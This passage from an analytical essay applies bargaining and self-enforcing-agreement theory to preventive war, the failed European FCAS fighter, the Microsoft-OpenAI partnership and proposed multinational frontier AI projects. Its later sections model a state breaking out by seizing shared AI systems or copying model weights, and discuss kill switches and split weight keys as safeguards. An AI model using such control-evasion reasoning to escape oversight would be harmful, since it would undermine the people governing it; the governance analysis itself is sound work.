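Greater patience, meaning a higher discount factor, made agreements easier to keep in the earlier examples, but it makes them harder to keep in Powell's. War begins in his example if state 1's chance of winning will rise above about 69% next year. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 lowers that threshold to about 58%. State 1 can hand over only one year's benefits before it grows stronger, and a more patient rival cares more about all the years that follow.

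### First strikes and strategic assets

Powell shows that the same condition explains other kinds of war. If attacking first gives a large advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike, which is itself a shift in power. Suppose either of two equal states would win 65% of the time by striking first, and war destroys 20% of what they are fighting over. Each could expect to get 52% of the total by attacking first, so no division can give both states at least that much.

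Fearon doubts that an advantage in striking first often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have thought the advantage was very large, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such an advantage more often makes another dispute harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept.

States may also bargain over something that makes its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. A state might be willing to give up a little territory but fear that its stronger rival will then ask for more. Fearon found in a later model that this need not cause war if power shifts smoothly with territory, because the stronger state can ask for a little at a time and its rival is never quite willing to fight over the next piece. War becomes a danger when an asset, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance of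 power all at once. In Powell's version, if war destroys 20% of the benefits, handing over the asset must raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

### When a government's interests differ from its country's

The analysis so far treats each state as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide on a war may gain from it even when it leaves their country worse off. Powell considers a government that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. Its domestic rivals might want to promise it a share of the benefits of peace, but once they take office they have no reason to keep that promise.

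Suppose a country has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the territory's value. It can expect 48% of the value by fighting, so it should prefer a settlement that gives it half. But whichever party is in power takes 80% of whatever the country gets, and the other party gets the rest. The current government has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. The government can therefore expect about 36% of the territory's value from war and only 25% from the settlement.

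The other country can't solve the problem with a better offer, because the government would need a settlement worth about 71% of the territory and the other country would rather fight than give up more than 68%. Peace would be easy if both governments were sure of staying in power whatever happened.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause such a war are "exceedingly rare". In the example above, state 1's chance of winning has to more than double in a year. Ordinary economic growth doesn't do that, but a new weapon might. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superhuman AI. Fearon gives more weight to such wars and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from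 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

A state also has to be fairly sure that the shift is coming before it attacks. In the last row of the table, state 2 attacks because it is sure that state 1's chance of winning will rise to 80%. If state 2 thinks the rise may not happen, it has a reason to wait, because without the rise state 1 could leave it up to 76 from next year on instead of 36. State 2 then attacks only if it thinks the chance of the rise is above about 78%. But a state that can't see what its rival is building may also attack to stop a weapon that doesn't exist.

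Better information doesn't always prevent war either. Powell points out that British leaders in the 1930s made concessions to Germany partly because they didn't know how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became convinced that nothing they were willing to concede would satisfy him.

War can destroy enough to deter an attack even when a very large shift in power is coming. If war destroyed 40% of the benefits in the example, the bargaining surplus would be 40. State 2 would then accept peace even if state 1 were certain to win any war from next year on. A valuable joint project could make an attack less attractive because the two states would lose more by fighting, provided the attacker couldn't keep the project for itself.

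Peace can be costly too, because states have to arm to protect it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that deterring a nuclear-armed Soviet Union forever might cost so much that it would "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, and the Soviet nuclear force grew. The case shows that a government can see a major shift in power coming, consider a preventive war and decide against it, though we can't tell from one case how common such restraint is.

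Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the problem that caused the war. In the example, war eliminates one side, so nobody has to trust a promise afterwards. But many wars end in a settlement, and the declining state must then rely on the rival it didn't trust before. The paper models war as a series of battles with chances to negotiate throughout. A preventive attack makes more sense if it can destroy the source of the rival's growing strength than if it only delays that growth.

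### The joint European fighter

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) shows how a shared technology project can fail without any threat of force. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined later. They planned a new fighter jet, drones to fly with it and a digital network called the combat cloud. The jet was due to replace France's Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters around 2040, and the whole programme would have cost roughly €100 billion.

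In 2019 the French company Dassault agreed to lead work on the fighter, while Airbus took charge of the drones and the combat cloud. They later fell out over who controlled the programme and who owned the technology. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*, which draws on a Euronews report, says that Dassault wanted to be the main manufacturer and believed it had the expertise to build a fighter "from A to Z". Airbus wanted a more balanced partnership, but Dassault reportedly refused to give it patents or sensitive information.

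In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, questioned whether Germany and France needed the same aircraft. France wanted a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany didn't. According to Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026), the French president's office replied that the countries' military needs had not changed and had included France's nuclear role from the start. Airbus offered to support two separate fighters. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rose, 2026) reports that the two governments gave up on the joint aircraft in June because of the rivalry between the companies.

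The agreement never settled how much control Dassault's experience entitled it to, and this explains the dispute better than the idea that one member outgrew its partners. Dassault had already built the Rafale when the project began, so its confidence that it could manage alone was not new, and Airbus offered to build a separate jet after the dispute had become serious. Spain's arrival made the question of control harder to settle, because Airbus then represented the industries of two of the three countries.

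The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, gave a similar explanation on 9 November 2026. According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, he thought the founders had paid too much attention to the political vision and too little to the organisation and the contracts. He also insisted that governments weren't to blame, though as a minister in one of them he may have had an interest in saying so.

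The partners kept part of the agreement. In July President Emmanuel Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and its engine had stopped but that cooperation on other parts, including the combat cloud, would continue. A and B similarly switched to a smaller agreement.

Germany also gave up the joint fighter before choosing an alternative. By November it was considering an Airbus-led European project or the fighter programme of the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan, and it planned to decide in the first quarter of 2027. Joining the three countries' programme would require their consent and perhaps a long renegotiation. Germany's outside option therefore looked uncertain rather than newly attractive, and the deadlock had probably reduced what it could expect from staying in the joint project.

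## How did the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI change as each gained alternatives?

Unlike the joint European fighter project, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has survived, even though both companies have found alternatives to each other. They have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019 and published the main terms of the most important versions, which show much of what each side gave up.

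### The original bargain

OpenAI needed money and computers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In July it announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft would also be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, stressed in Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology.

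Microsoft's rights grew as it invested more. It put in another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, Quartz reports. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described what it got in return when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. It also gained a share of OpenAI's profits, the right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI and a say in major decisions affecting the commercial use of the technology.

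In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, hundreds of employees said they would go, and the board reinstated Altman within days. Microsoft evidently had an outside option that didn't depend on its contract, because it might be able to hire the people who had built the models.

### What the AGI clause did

The original agreement tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but press accounts disagree about what Microsoft would then have lost. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) says that reaching AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) says the clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. However, The Decoder's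 *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030.

Before the AGI clause changed in October 2025, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. On that wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models but had none to the AGI itself. Nadella also testified that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology developed after AGI, which supports this reading.

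The agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 extended its licence for OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models OpenAI built after reaching AGI. Reaching AGI would still have ended the licence's exclusivity, OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research. That research included the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop models and the models it kept for internal use. Microsoft would have kept its rights to other models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code that runs them. By the time the companies removed the AGI clause in 2026, it could no longer have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's products.

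### Looser ties in 2025

Microsoft's exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider was the first part of the agreement to end. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, which let it take on new work before OpenAI offered the work to another provider (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. The remaining terms were to run through 2030.

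Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal that October, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The conversion required Microsoft's approval. Under the new agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Nadella testified that the restructuring also removed a cap on Microsoft's returns. OpenAI could now put some products on other clouds, but its application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software use its models, stayed exclusive to Azure until AGI. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

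### Amazon's offer and the end of exclusivity

Amazon then gave OpenAI a much better alternative. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) describes the deal Amazon and OpenAI announced in February 2026. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use Amazon's chips. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents.

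On 27 February, the day of OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the October terms had not changed. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it stayed the same. Calls to OpenAI's models through a "stateless" API, which keeps no memory between requests, would still run on Azure, even if customers made them through Amazon. Frontier would also stay on Azure.

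This settled the matter only briefly. Microsoft considered legal action over a possible breach of contract, according to the Irish Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, says that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud prompted new talks, which Altman and Nadella conducted personally.

The amendment that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. The products still launch on Azure first, unless Microsoft is unable to support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

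| | Where OpenAI's systems run | Microsoft's licence | What reaching AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | On Azure only | Pre-AGI technology | AGI falls outside the licence |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Continues through 2030 | AGI falls outside the licence |
| October 2025 | Other clouds allowed, but the API stays on Azure | Exclusive, extended through 2032 | Exclusivity, revenue share and research access end |
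| April 2026 | Any cloud, with new products on Azure first | Non-exclusive through 2032 | No stated effect |

OpenAI also told the press that it would wind down transfers of frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needed to sell its products. This would limit how much Microsoft could learn from OpenAI and use in competing models.

These terms seem to have lasted. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision in July, but Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in April. In late October, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (Infobae, 2026) still described the April agreement as binding.

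### Why a looser agreement was easier to keep

Microsoft's alternatives had improved too. In November 2025 it announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and a deal under which Anthropic would use $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft's OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. Microsoft was also free to build its own frontier models, but if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached, the October agreement limited how much computing power it could use.

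The example of A and B shows why two partners in this position might prefer a less demanding agreement. Suppose both of their outside options rise from 6 to 7.5. To stay honest under the full agreement, each needs 3 more than its outside option, or 21 in total, but the agreement earns only 20. Under the smaller agreement, each needs only 1.5 more than its outside option, or 18 in total. That agreement earns 18, so it just holds.

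Exclusivity became harder to sustain once Amazon was willing to invest in OpenAI and sell its products, because OpenAI then had more to gain by breaking its promise. Ending exclusivity let OpenAI accept Amazon's offer and keep working with Microsoft. But OpenAI may also earn more by selling through every cloud, in which case the looser agreement was worth more to the two companies than the exclusive one. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, compared with an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year. Microsoft doesn't separate cloud fees from the revenue share, so these figures can't show whether ending exclusivity caused the increase.

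The agreement helped create each company's outside options, whereas in the simple model those options change for reasons unrelated to the agreement. OpenAI arranged to use Google's cloud in the summer of 2025, after Microsoft had given up exclusivity on new capacity. Microsoft announced its investment in Anthropic a month after gaining the right to pursue AGI with other partners. Each change in the terms gave both companies more room to find alternatives, and those alternatives then put pressure on the remaining terms.

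### What Microsoft's stake replaced

Exclusivity had guaranteed Microsoft a part in OpenAI's growth by bringing the business to Azure. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and the revenue share now give it part of the proceeds even when OpenAI sells through a competitor. Suppose OpenAI sells an extra $10 billion a year through Amazon, which costs Microsoft $1.5 billion in cloud profits. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so unless the payments had reached the cap, Microsoft would receive $2 billion and gain $500 million overall, before counting any rise in the value of its stake.

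The stake also made a lawsuit more expensive for Microsoft. If a lawsuit had reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft's $135 billion holding would have lost $13.5 billion. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI as a customer, with OpenAI accounting for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or roughly $280 billion. These figures may help explain why Microsoft didn't sue, although it may also have doubted that it would win.

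But the stake is a weak hostage, because the published terms don't make Microsoft forfeit its shares if it promotes Anthropic's models or builds its own. Microsoft could compete with OpenAI and still profit from OpenAI's success. It would lose money on its shares only if its own actions made OpenAI less valuable. The published terms don't give OpenAI a matching stake in Microsoft. OpenAI is bound mainly by its obligations to buy Azure services and share its revenue.

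Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has also shrunk, from about 27% after the restructuring to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. Microsoft hasn't said why. A smaller stake gives Microsoft a smaller share of what OpenAI earns elsewhere, so if the stake keeps shrinking, it will replace less of what exclusivity used to provide.

### A threshold that nobody could measure

Microsoft gave up little by agreeing to the AGI clause, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy at the time, according to The Information. By 2025 the clause had become a serious risk. OODA Loop describes a report that OpenAI's executives, including Altman, thought they could soon declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark. Microsoft was pressing to remove the clause.

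The original test for AGI was hard to apply because reasonable people could disagree about whether a system met it. The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone decided whether AGI had been reached, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. This power gave OpenAI leverage even if it never declared AGI.

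The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test, under which OpenAI's systems also had to be able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they are a poor guide to what a system can do. A moderately capable product might earn that much if it sold widely, and OpenAI might earn nothing from a far more powerful system that it did not release.

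The October agreement required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but a great deal still depended on a vague definition. If the revenue share cost OpenAI $8 billion a year, getting the panel's verdict a year earlier would save it $8 billion, and Microsoft would have an equal incentive to delay the verdict. An expert judgement about AGI is also much harder for both sides to check than a published price.

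The two companies removed the clause before anyone had used it, so we don't know how a panel would have ruled or whether the loser would have accepted the ruling. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Irish Times that Microsoft gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty". OpenAI gave up a way to end its payments early and gained the freedom to sell anywhere.

Besides its role in dividing income, the clause had kept AGI out of the licence held by OpenAI's main investor. This served OpenAI's aim, stated in 2019, that everyone should share the benefits of AGI. Microsoft will now have rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 however capable they become. As techyes.pages.dev points out, OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

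### How much depended on the courts

The prospect of future business helped hold this partnership together, and so did each company's ability to ask a court to enforce the contract. Microsoft's legal rights mattered in October 2025, when OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. Its threat of legal action may also have helped it win a guaranteed revenue share in April 2026. If no court could have enforced the contract, OpenAI could have sold through Amazon without asking Microsoft, and Microsoft could have withheld computing or used OpenAI's models without paying.

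Explanations of why each company agreed to the changes rest mostly on unnamed sources, and Nadella testified for a defendant. Foley quotes analysts who suggest reasons why Microsoft and OpenAI might have dropped exclusivity even if Amazon had never offered to invest. One thought the April amendment would ease regulators' concerns about customers being locked in to Microsoft. Another pointed out that companies were generally moving towards using several AI suppliers.

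## Would states stay in a shared frontier AI project after a breakthrough?

Microsoft and OpenAI could each threaten to sue, but states that built frontier AI together could not rely on a court to restrain their strongest member. Researchers have proposed several such projects but have written far more about how to start one than about how it would survive a breakthrough.

### The proposals and their exits

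In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It is a plan for "AI bridge powers", countries that have good AI researchers and some computing power, but too little to keep up on their own with the United States and China. These countries would share the cost of training frontier models, and each could then run the models at home. They could take part to different degrees, but the blueprint sets no terms for a member that leaves.

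Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a project in which the United States would work with private companies and with allies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan. The computers would be in the United States, and the American government would probably make the final decisions. Allies "could always withdraw participation", which Belfield expects would force the Americans to keep the support of most of them. But this threat works only while the project needs the allies. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

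The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of states that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes. Eight other founding members would share 15%, and the rest would go to later members and to countries that stay out but follow the rules. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

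Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, but the plan guards against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the models' weights and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use them. These safeguards matter because enforcing the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, and the United States, with 52%, could block any attempt to enforce it against itself.

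In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes having one or more companies develop AGI and encouraging foreign governments and citizens to buy shares in them. A government could leave by selling its shares, or it could keep them and compete, because buying shares would not oblige it to give up its own AI programme. Bostrom thinks rivals such as China might keep building their own systems even if they had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect their property.

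Bostrom is not very confident in his model and mainly wants people to be able to compare it with others. Forethought describes most of its work on the subject as more like work in progress in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), and has no current plans to take it further.

In mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no frontier AGI project run by an international organisation or, at least publicly, by a national government. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues found no direct precedent for a multinational one. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes looser collaborations, such as the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres and laboratories develop large models for science. It also describes work by GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on training models across several sites without moving the data.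 A joint frontier project founded after these accounts would be about a year old at most by December 2026, too young to show how members behave after a breakthrough.

### What a member would gain and lose

None of these proposals applies the theory of self-enforcing agreements. What follows is an inference from that theory, and the payoffs for A and B are invented. With a forfeitable stake, a member keeps the agreement if

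*g* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*c* − *u*) + *k*

| | What it would consist of for a member state |
|---|---|
| Cooperative payoff (*c*) | Its share of the profits, access to the models and a say in how they behave, minus what it contributes |
| Outside option (*u*) | What it could buy from foreign companies, build alone or build with other partners, minus the cost of any sanctions |
| One-time gain (*g*) | What it could get by seizing chips, copying a model or secretly using shared research before the others respond |
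| Discount factor (*d*) | How much its government cares about later years, and how likely it thinks the project is to last |
| Forfeitable stake (*k*) | Equity, deposits or equipment that the others can take away if it cheats |

High costs give members a reason to stay in a shared project. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of AI chips will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. The projection is rough, and Belfield's estimate for the same year ranges from $10 billion to $100 billion. If ten members shared a $21 billion cluster equally, each would pay $2.1 billion, and a member that left to build its own would pay ten times as much. Rising costs widen the gap between *c* and *u* for countries that can't easily afford to build alone.

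The United States, by contrast, could probably continue without its partners. Its reasons to include them are money, researchers and the supply of chips, which depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to build a rival project together, but he questions how credible this threat would be because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

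A member's outside option also depends on how it leaves. Under Forethought's plan, a country outside the project still gets a share of the profits and can buy access to some models if it doesn't train frontier models without permission. A country that breaks this rule loses both and can't take part in AI-related trade. So a member could leave fairly comfortably if it only wanted to stop paying, but would lose more if it wanted to compete. These penalties would deter it from competing only as long as it still needed to trade with the others.

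The discount factor is harder to judge. Governments change, and a new one may not value the benefits its predecessor joined for. A project to build AGI also has an obvious end point. If members think they will need each other much less after that, they face something like the known last period that makes agreements unravel. Sharing profits from AGI for decades would avoid this problem, provided that members expect whoever controls the AGI to keep paying.

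### A better method, more chips or a copied model

In the usual example, A and B each earn 10 a period in the project and 6 outside it, and either could make a one-time gain of 12 by cheating. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no stake, A stays honest until its outside option rises above 7 or its gain from cheating rises above 16.

Suppose A's own laboratory finds a training method that needs far fewer chips. A can now do alone what it previously needed partners for, which raises its outside option. If the rise is modest, a small concession from B would keep A in the project, but B may not know about the discovery. AI companies protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret, as Abecassis and colleagues note, and A could do the same, staying in the project and collecting its share while using the discovery at home. The damage would be limited if other laboratories soon found the method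 too, since A's advantage would then be temporary.

A large lead in computing power also raises the outside option, and probably for longer, since rivals need time to obtain chips and electricity. In a US-led project, the United States would have such a lead from the start. According to October 2025 data cited by Abecassis and colleagues, American AI computing power was equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips, a standard Nvidia model, compared with 79,000 for the rest of the G7.

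Large data centres are at least easier to see than a new method, so the partners can adjust the terms before the leading member cheats. They may also be able to stop supplying it with AI chips. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that these chips wear out and become obsolete. Without new ones, the member's lead would shrink over several years. The threat would not do much to deter a member that expected to need only one more year, or that could make its own chips by then.

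A bridge power might get the extra chips from outside the partnership. The bridge powers depend on chips sold by American companies, so the United States could offer one of them a generous supply in return for leaving. Amazon put similar pressure on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft when it offered OpenAI money and chips.

Copying the trained model mainly raises the one-time gain. If the copy adds 8, A's gain rises to 20. That exceeds the 16 A would lose later, so A needs a stake of at least 4 to stay honest. The copy loses value as the project trains better models, so on its own it improves A's outside option only for a while. A copy that could do AI research would be more dangerous, because A could use it to develop its successors.

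The members could remove the gain from copying the model by releasing it to everyone. But then A would have the model whether or not it stayed in the project, which would raise its outside option.

### A lead that rules out punishment

So far, the other members could always punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it. That stops working if the cheat's lead becomes large enough. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a lead might grow that large. In its scenario, AGI speeds up AI research and quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Whoever controlled it might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building their own superintelligence. The paper is about the first project to build AGI, but a member that seized the shared project's systems could hope for the same result.

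Suppose a successful breakout would let A earn 20 a period forever, which is everything A and B now earn together. If the attempt fails, A falls back to earning 6 a period. Either way, A gains 12 at the start. If *p* is the chance of success, A can expect to earn 6 + 14*p* in each later period. A stays honest only if this is no more than 7, so *p* can be at most 1/14, or about 7%.

More patience raises this limit, but never above 4/14, or about 29%. With a discount factor of 0.95, A stays honest if its chance of success is no more than about 24%. Once the chance passes 4/14, A expects to earn more in every later period by breaking out than by cooperating, so more patience gives it even more reason to leave.

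Harsher punishment would help, but the others can impose it only if the breakout fails. If failure left A with nothing instead of 6 a period, the limit would rise from 7% to 35%. A stake of 4 that A lost only after a failed attempt would raise the limit to about 13%. If A were certain to succeed, it would take a stake of 52 to keep A in the project, and the others would have to be able to seize that stake even though they could no longer punish A in other ways.

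An earlier Forethought report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments after one member had gained a decisive advantage.

The project's own success may create this situation. Members pool their money, chips and researchers, hoping to build something none of them could build alone. The better the result, the more a member could gain by taking it. States would have less reason to join a mediocre project, but it would also give no member the means to dominate the rest.

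A member that hopes to seize the result of a breakthrough has to stay in the project until then, because only members will have access to it. In other agreements, a party that expects a good outside offer could leave early, since the offer would come whether or not it had cooperated. In a shared AI project, even a member that plans to break out may follow the rules for years, so the others could learn little from its record about what it would do after a breakthrough.

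Members that expect to be left behind have reason to keep back their best researchers or build a system of their own, because they are paying for one that somebody else may take. MIRI foresees a similar spiral in its proposal for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. A state might race to build superintelligence if it thought nobody could stop it in time. Other states that had their own chips and doubted they could stop the first might then abandon the agreement and race too.

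### How long would a lead last?

The 7% limit applies if A's lead is permanent. If rivals can catch up, A needs a much better chance of success to make a breakout worthwhile. The table shows the chance of success above which A would break out, assuming it returns to earning 6 a period when its lead ends.

| What A earns each period while it leads | Lead lasts 1 period | 2 periods | 5 periods | Permanent |
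|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never worthwhile | 69% | 37% | 25% |
| 20 | 36% | 20% | 11% | 7% |
| 50 | 11% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

AI developers' recent leads over their rivals have been short. Abecassis and colleagues reported in November 2025 that some open models, whose weights anyone can download, nearly matched the best closed ones in certain capabilities after about three months. In their comparison of national strategies, they put the lag for released open models at more than six months. They also mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the leading models while spending less. If one period is a year and rivals need less than that to catch up, the first column applies, and a breakout looks like a poor gamble unless the short lead is very valuable.

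But these lags come from a market in which the leading companies sold their products and rivals could study them. A state that had broken out could keep its best system secret. Abecassis and colleagues also expect governments to restrict the release of dangerous open models, which would let the gap grow. A lead of a few months could also matter much more than it used to. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as 30 months did before.

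The case for a large gain depends on this kind of acceleration. Forethought considers a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A state that got there first could do with one chip what had previously taken 100,000, so its partners' control of the chip supply would hardly matter. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that leaders earn money from their systems and spend it on the next ones, while followers have to pay heavily to catch up.

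Neither argument is based on measurement. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how fast, how long-lasting or how concentrated such an acceleration would be. It also says that bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon catch up. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* reports that its author has since become more inclined to think that an acceleration based on better software alone would be relatively muted.

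The history of satellites gives the sceptics some support. The United States had a substantial lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s, yet Intelsat was competing with other countries' domestic systems in the 1970s and with regional ones in the 1980s. The comparison is weakest where it matters most, because an AI system, unlike a satellite, might be able to design a better successor.

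The evidence on past leads therefore suggests a small gain, but it comes from a period when people still did most of the research. A government could also be tempted to leave without being convinced that leads will compound. If it thinks a permanent lead would be worth 50 a period, a chance of success just above 2% is enough.

### The members left behind

A partner that sees a breakout coming may attack before it succeeds. Bostrom hopes that shared ownership would prevent this, because rivals who expect profits and some control have less reason to sabotage the project. But shared ownership can discourage sabotage only as long as they still expect those benefits.

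Suppose B earns 10 a period from the project and could destroy it with a cyberattack. After an attack, B would earn 5 a period, 1 less than its usual outside option, because the attack would also do B lasting harm. B has no reason to attack while it trusts A. If A breaks out, A may keep giving B 10 or may leave it only 2. B does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of still getting 10 is below three in eight.

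A would like to reassure B, since A would lose the project if B attacked, but like Powell's rising state, A can't make a credible promise. B's stake doesn't solve this problem, because A would decide what the stake was worth.

B's stake is more reassuring if A continues to need something from B. B might make equipment for A's chip factories, for example, or have a large share of the data centres on its own territory. Bostrom also suggests a political safeguard, which is that influential Americans who own shares in the AGI company would have a personal interest in protecting shareholders' rights, including those of foreigners. But he recognises that a company with enormous profits and few workers would be a tempting target for its government. A government that controlled the company might soon care less about what investors wanted.

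Belfield argues that a joint project would make a surprise attack less likely, because a single leader would find it hard to prepare an attack without the allies noticing. He also suggests sharing some information about training runs with rival states to reassure them. This would help as long as the project's members were acting together, but if one of them had already taken control, rival states might stop receiving that information.

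A kill switch gives B a milder alternative to an attack. B could stop the data centres without destroying them, and restart them if A proved trustworthy. But because a shutdown does less damage, B would also be more willing to order one on suspicion. If shutting down the project left B with 6 a period instead of 5, B would do so whenever it thought the chance of being paid was below one in two. Bostrom's version requires several countries to agree before the data centres stop, so that no single foreign government can halt the project.

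### Terms that might prevent a breakout

**Shares that adjust to members' alternatives.** Intelsat based its members' votes on how much they used the system. An AI project could instead base profits and votes on each member's computing power, so that a member whose alternatives improved would get more without having to threaten to leave. The main objection is that members would build more computing power of their own to claim a larger share, which would make it easier for them to leave. Forethought sees a similar danger in basing votes on population, because AI might allow a country to create vast numbers of digital citizens. It prefers fixed votes but concedes that these could become very disproportionate over time.

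Adjusting the shares can't solve the problem of a very large lead either. In the example, B can credibly give up only 1 per period, and no share it could offer would match what A might take alone.

Intelsat's founders agreed in 1964 to negotiate new terms later. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%. It had agreed to renegotiate because it wanted to start quickly and control the early decisions. All sides also expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to have more bargaining power later.

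AI might do the reverse. Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A member that had a decisive lead by then would be negotiating with partners that had no leverage left. Renegotiating before each new generation of models would be safer. Members of Belfield's project could do this when they decide, roughly every one or two years, whether to pay for the next cluster. But they would have to move much faster than Intelsat's members, whose new agreement took effect four years after the opening conference.

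**Splitting what a member would need to continue alone** can keep that member in the project. Suppose all the project's chips are in A's territory and a discovery raises A's outside option to 8. A would need 11 a period to stay honest, but it receives 10. If the partners had spread the chips between them, A's outside option might be only 6. A would then need 9, so it would stay honest even if the split made the project less efficient and each member received only 9.5.

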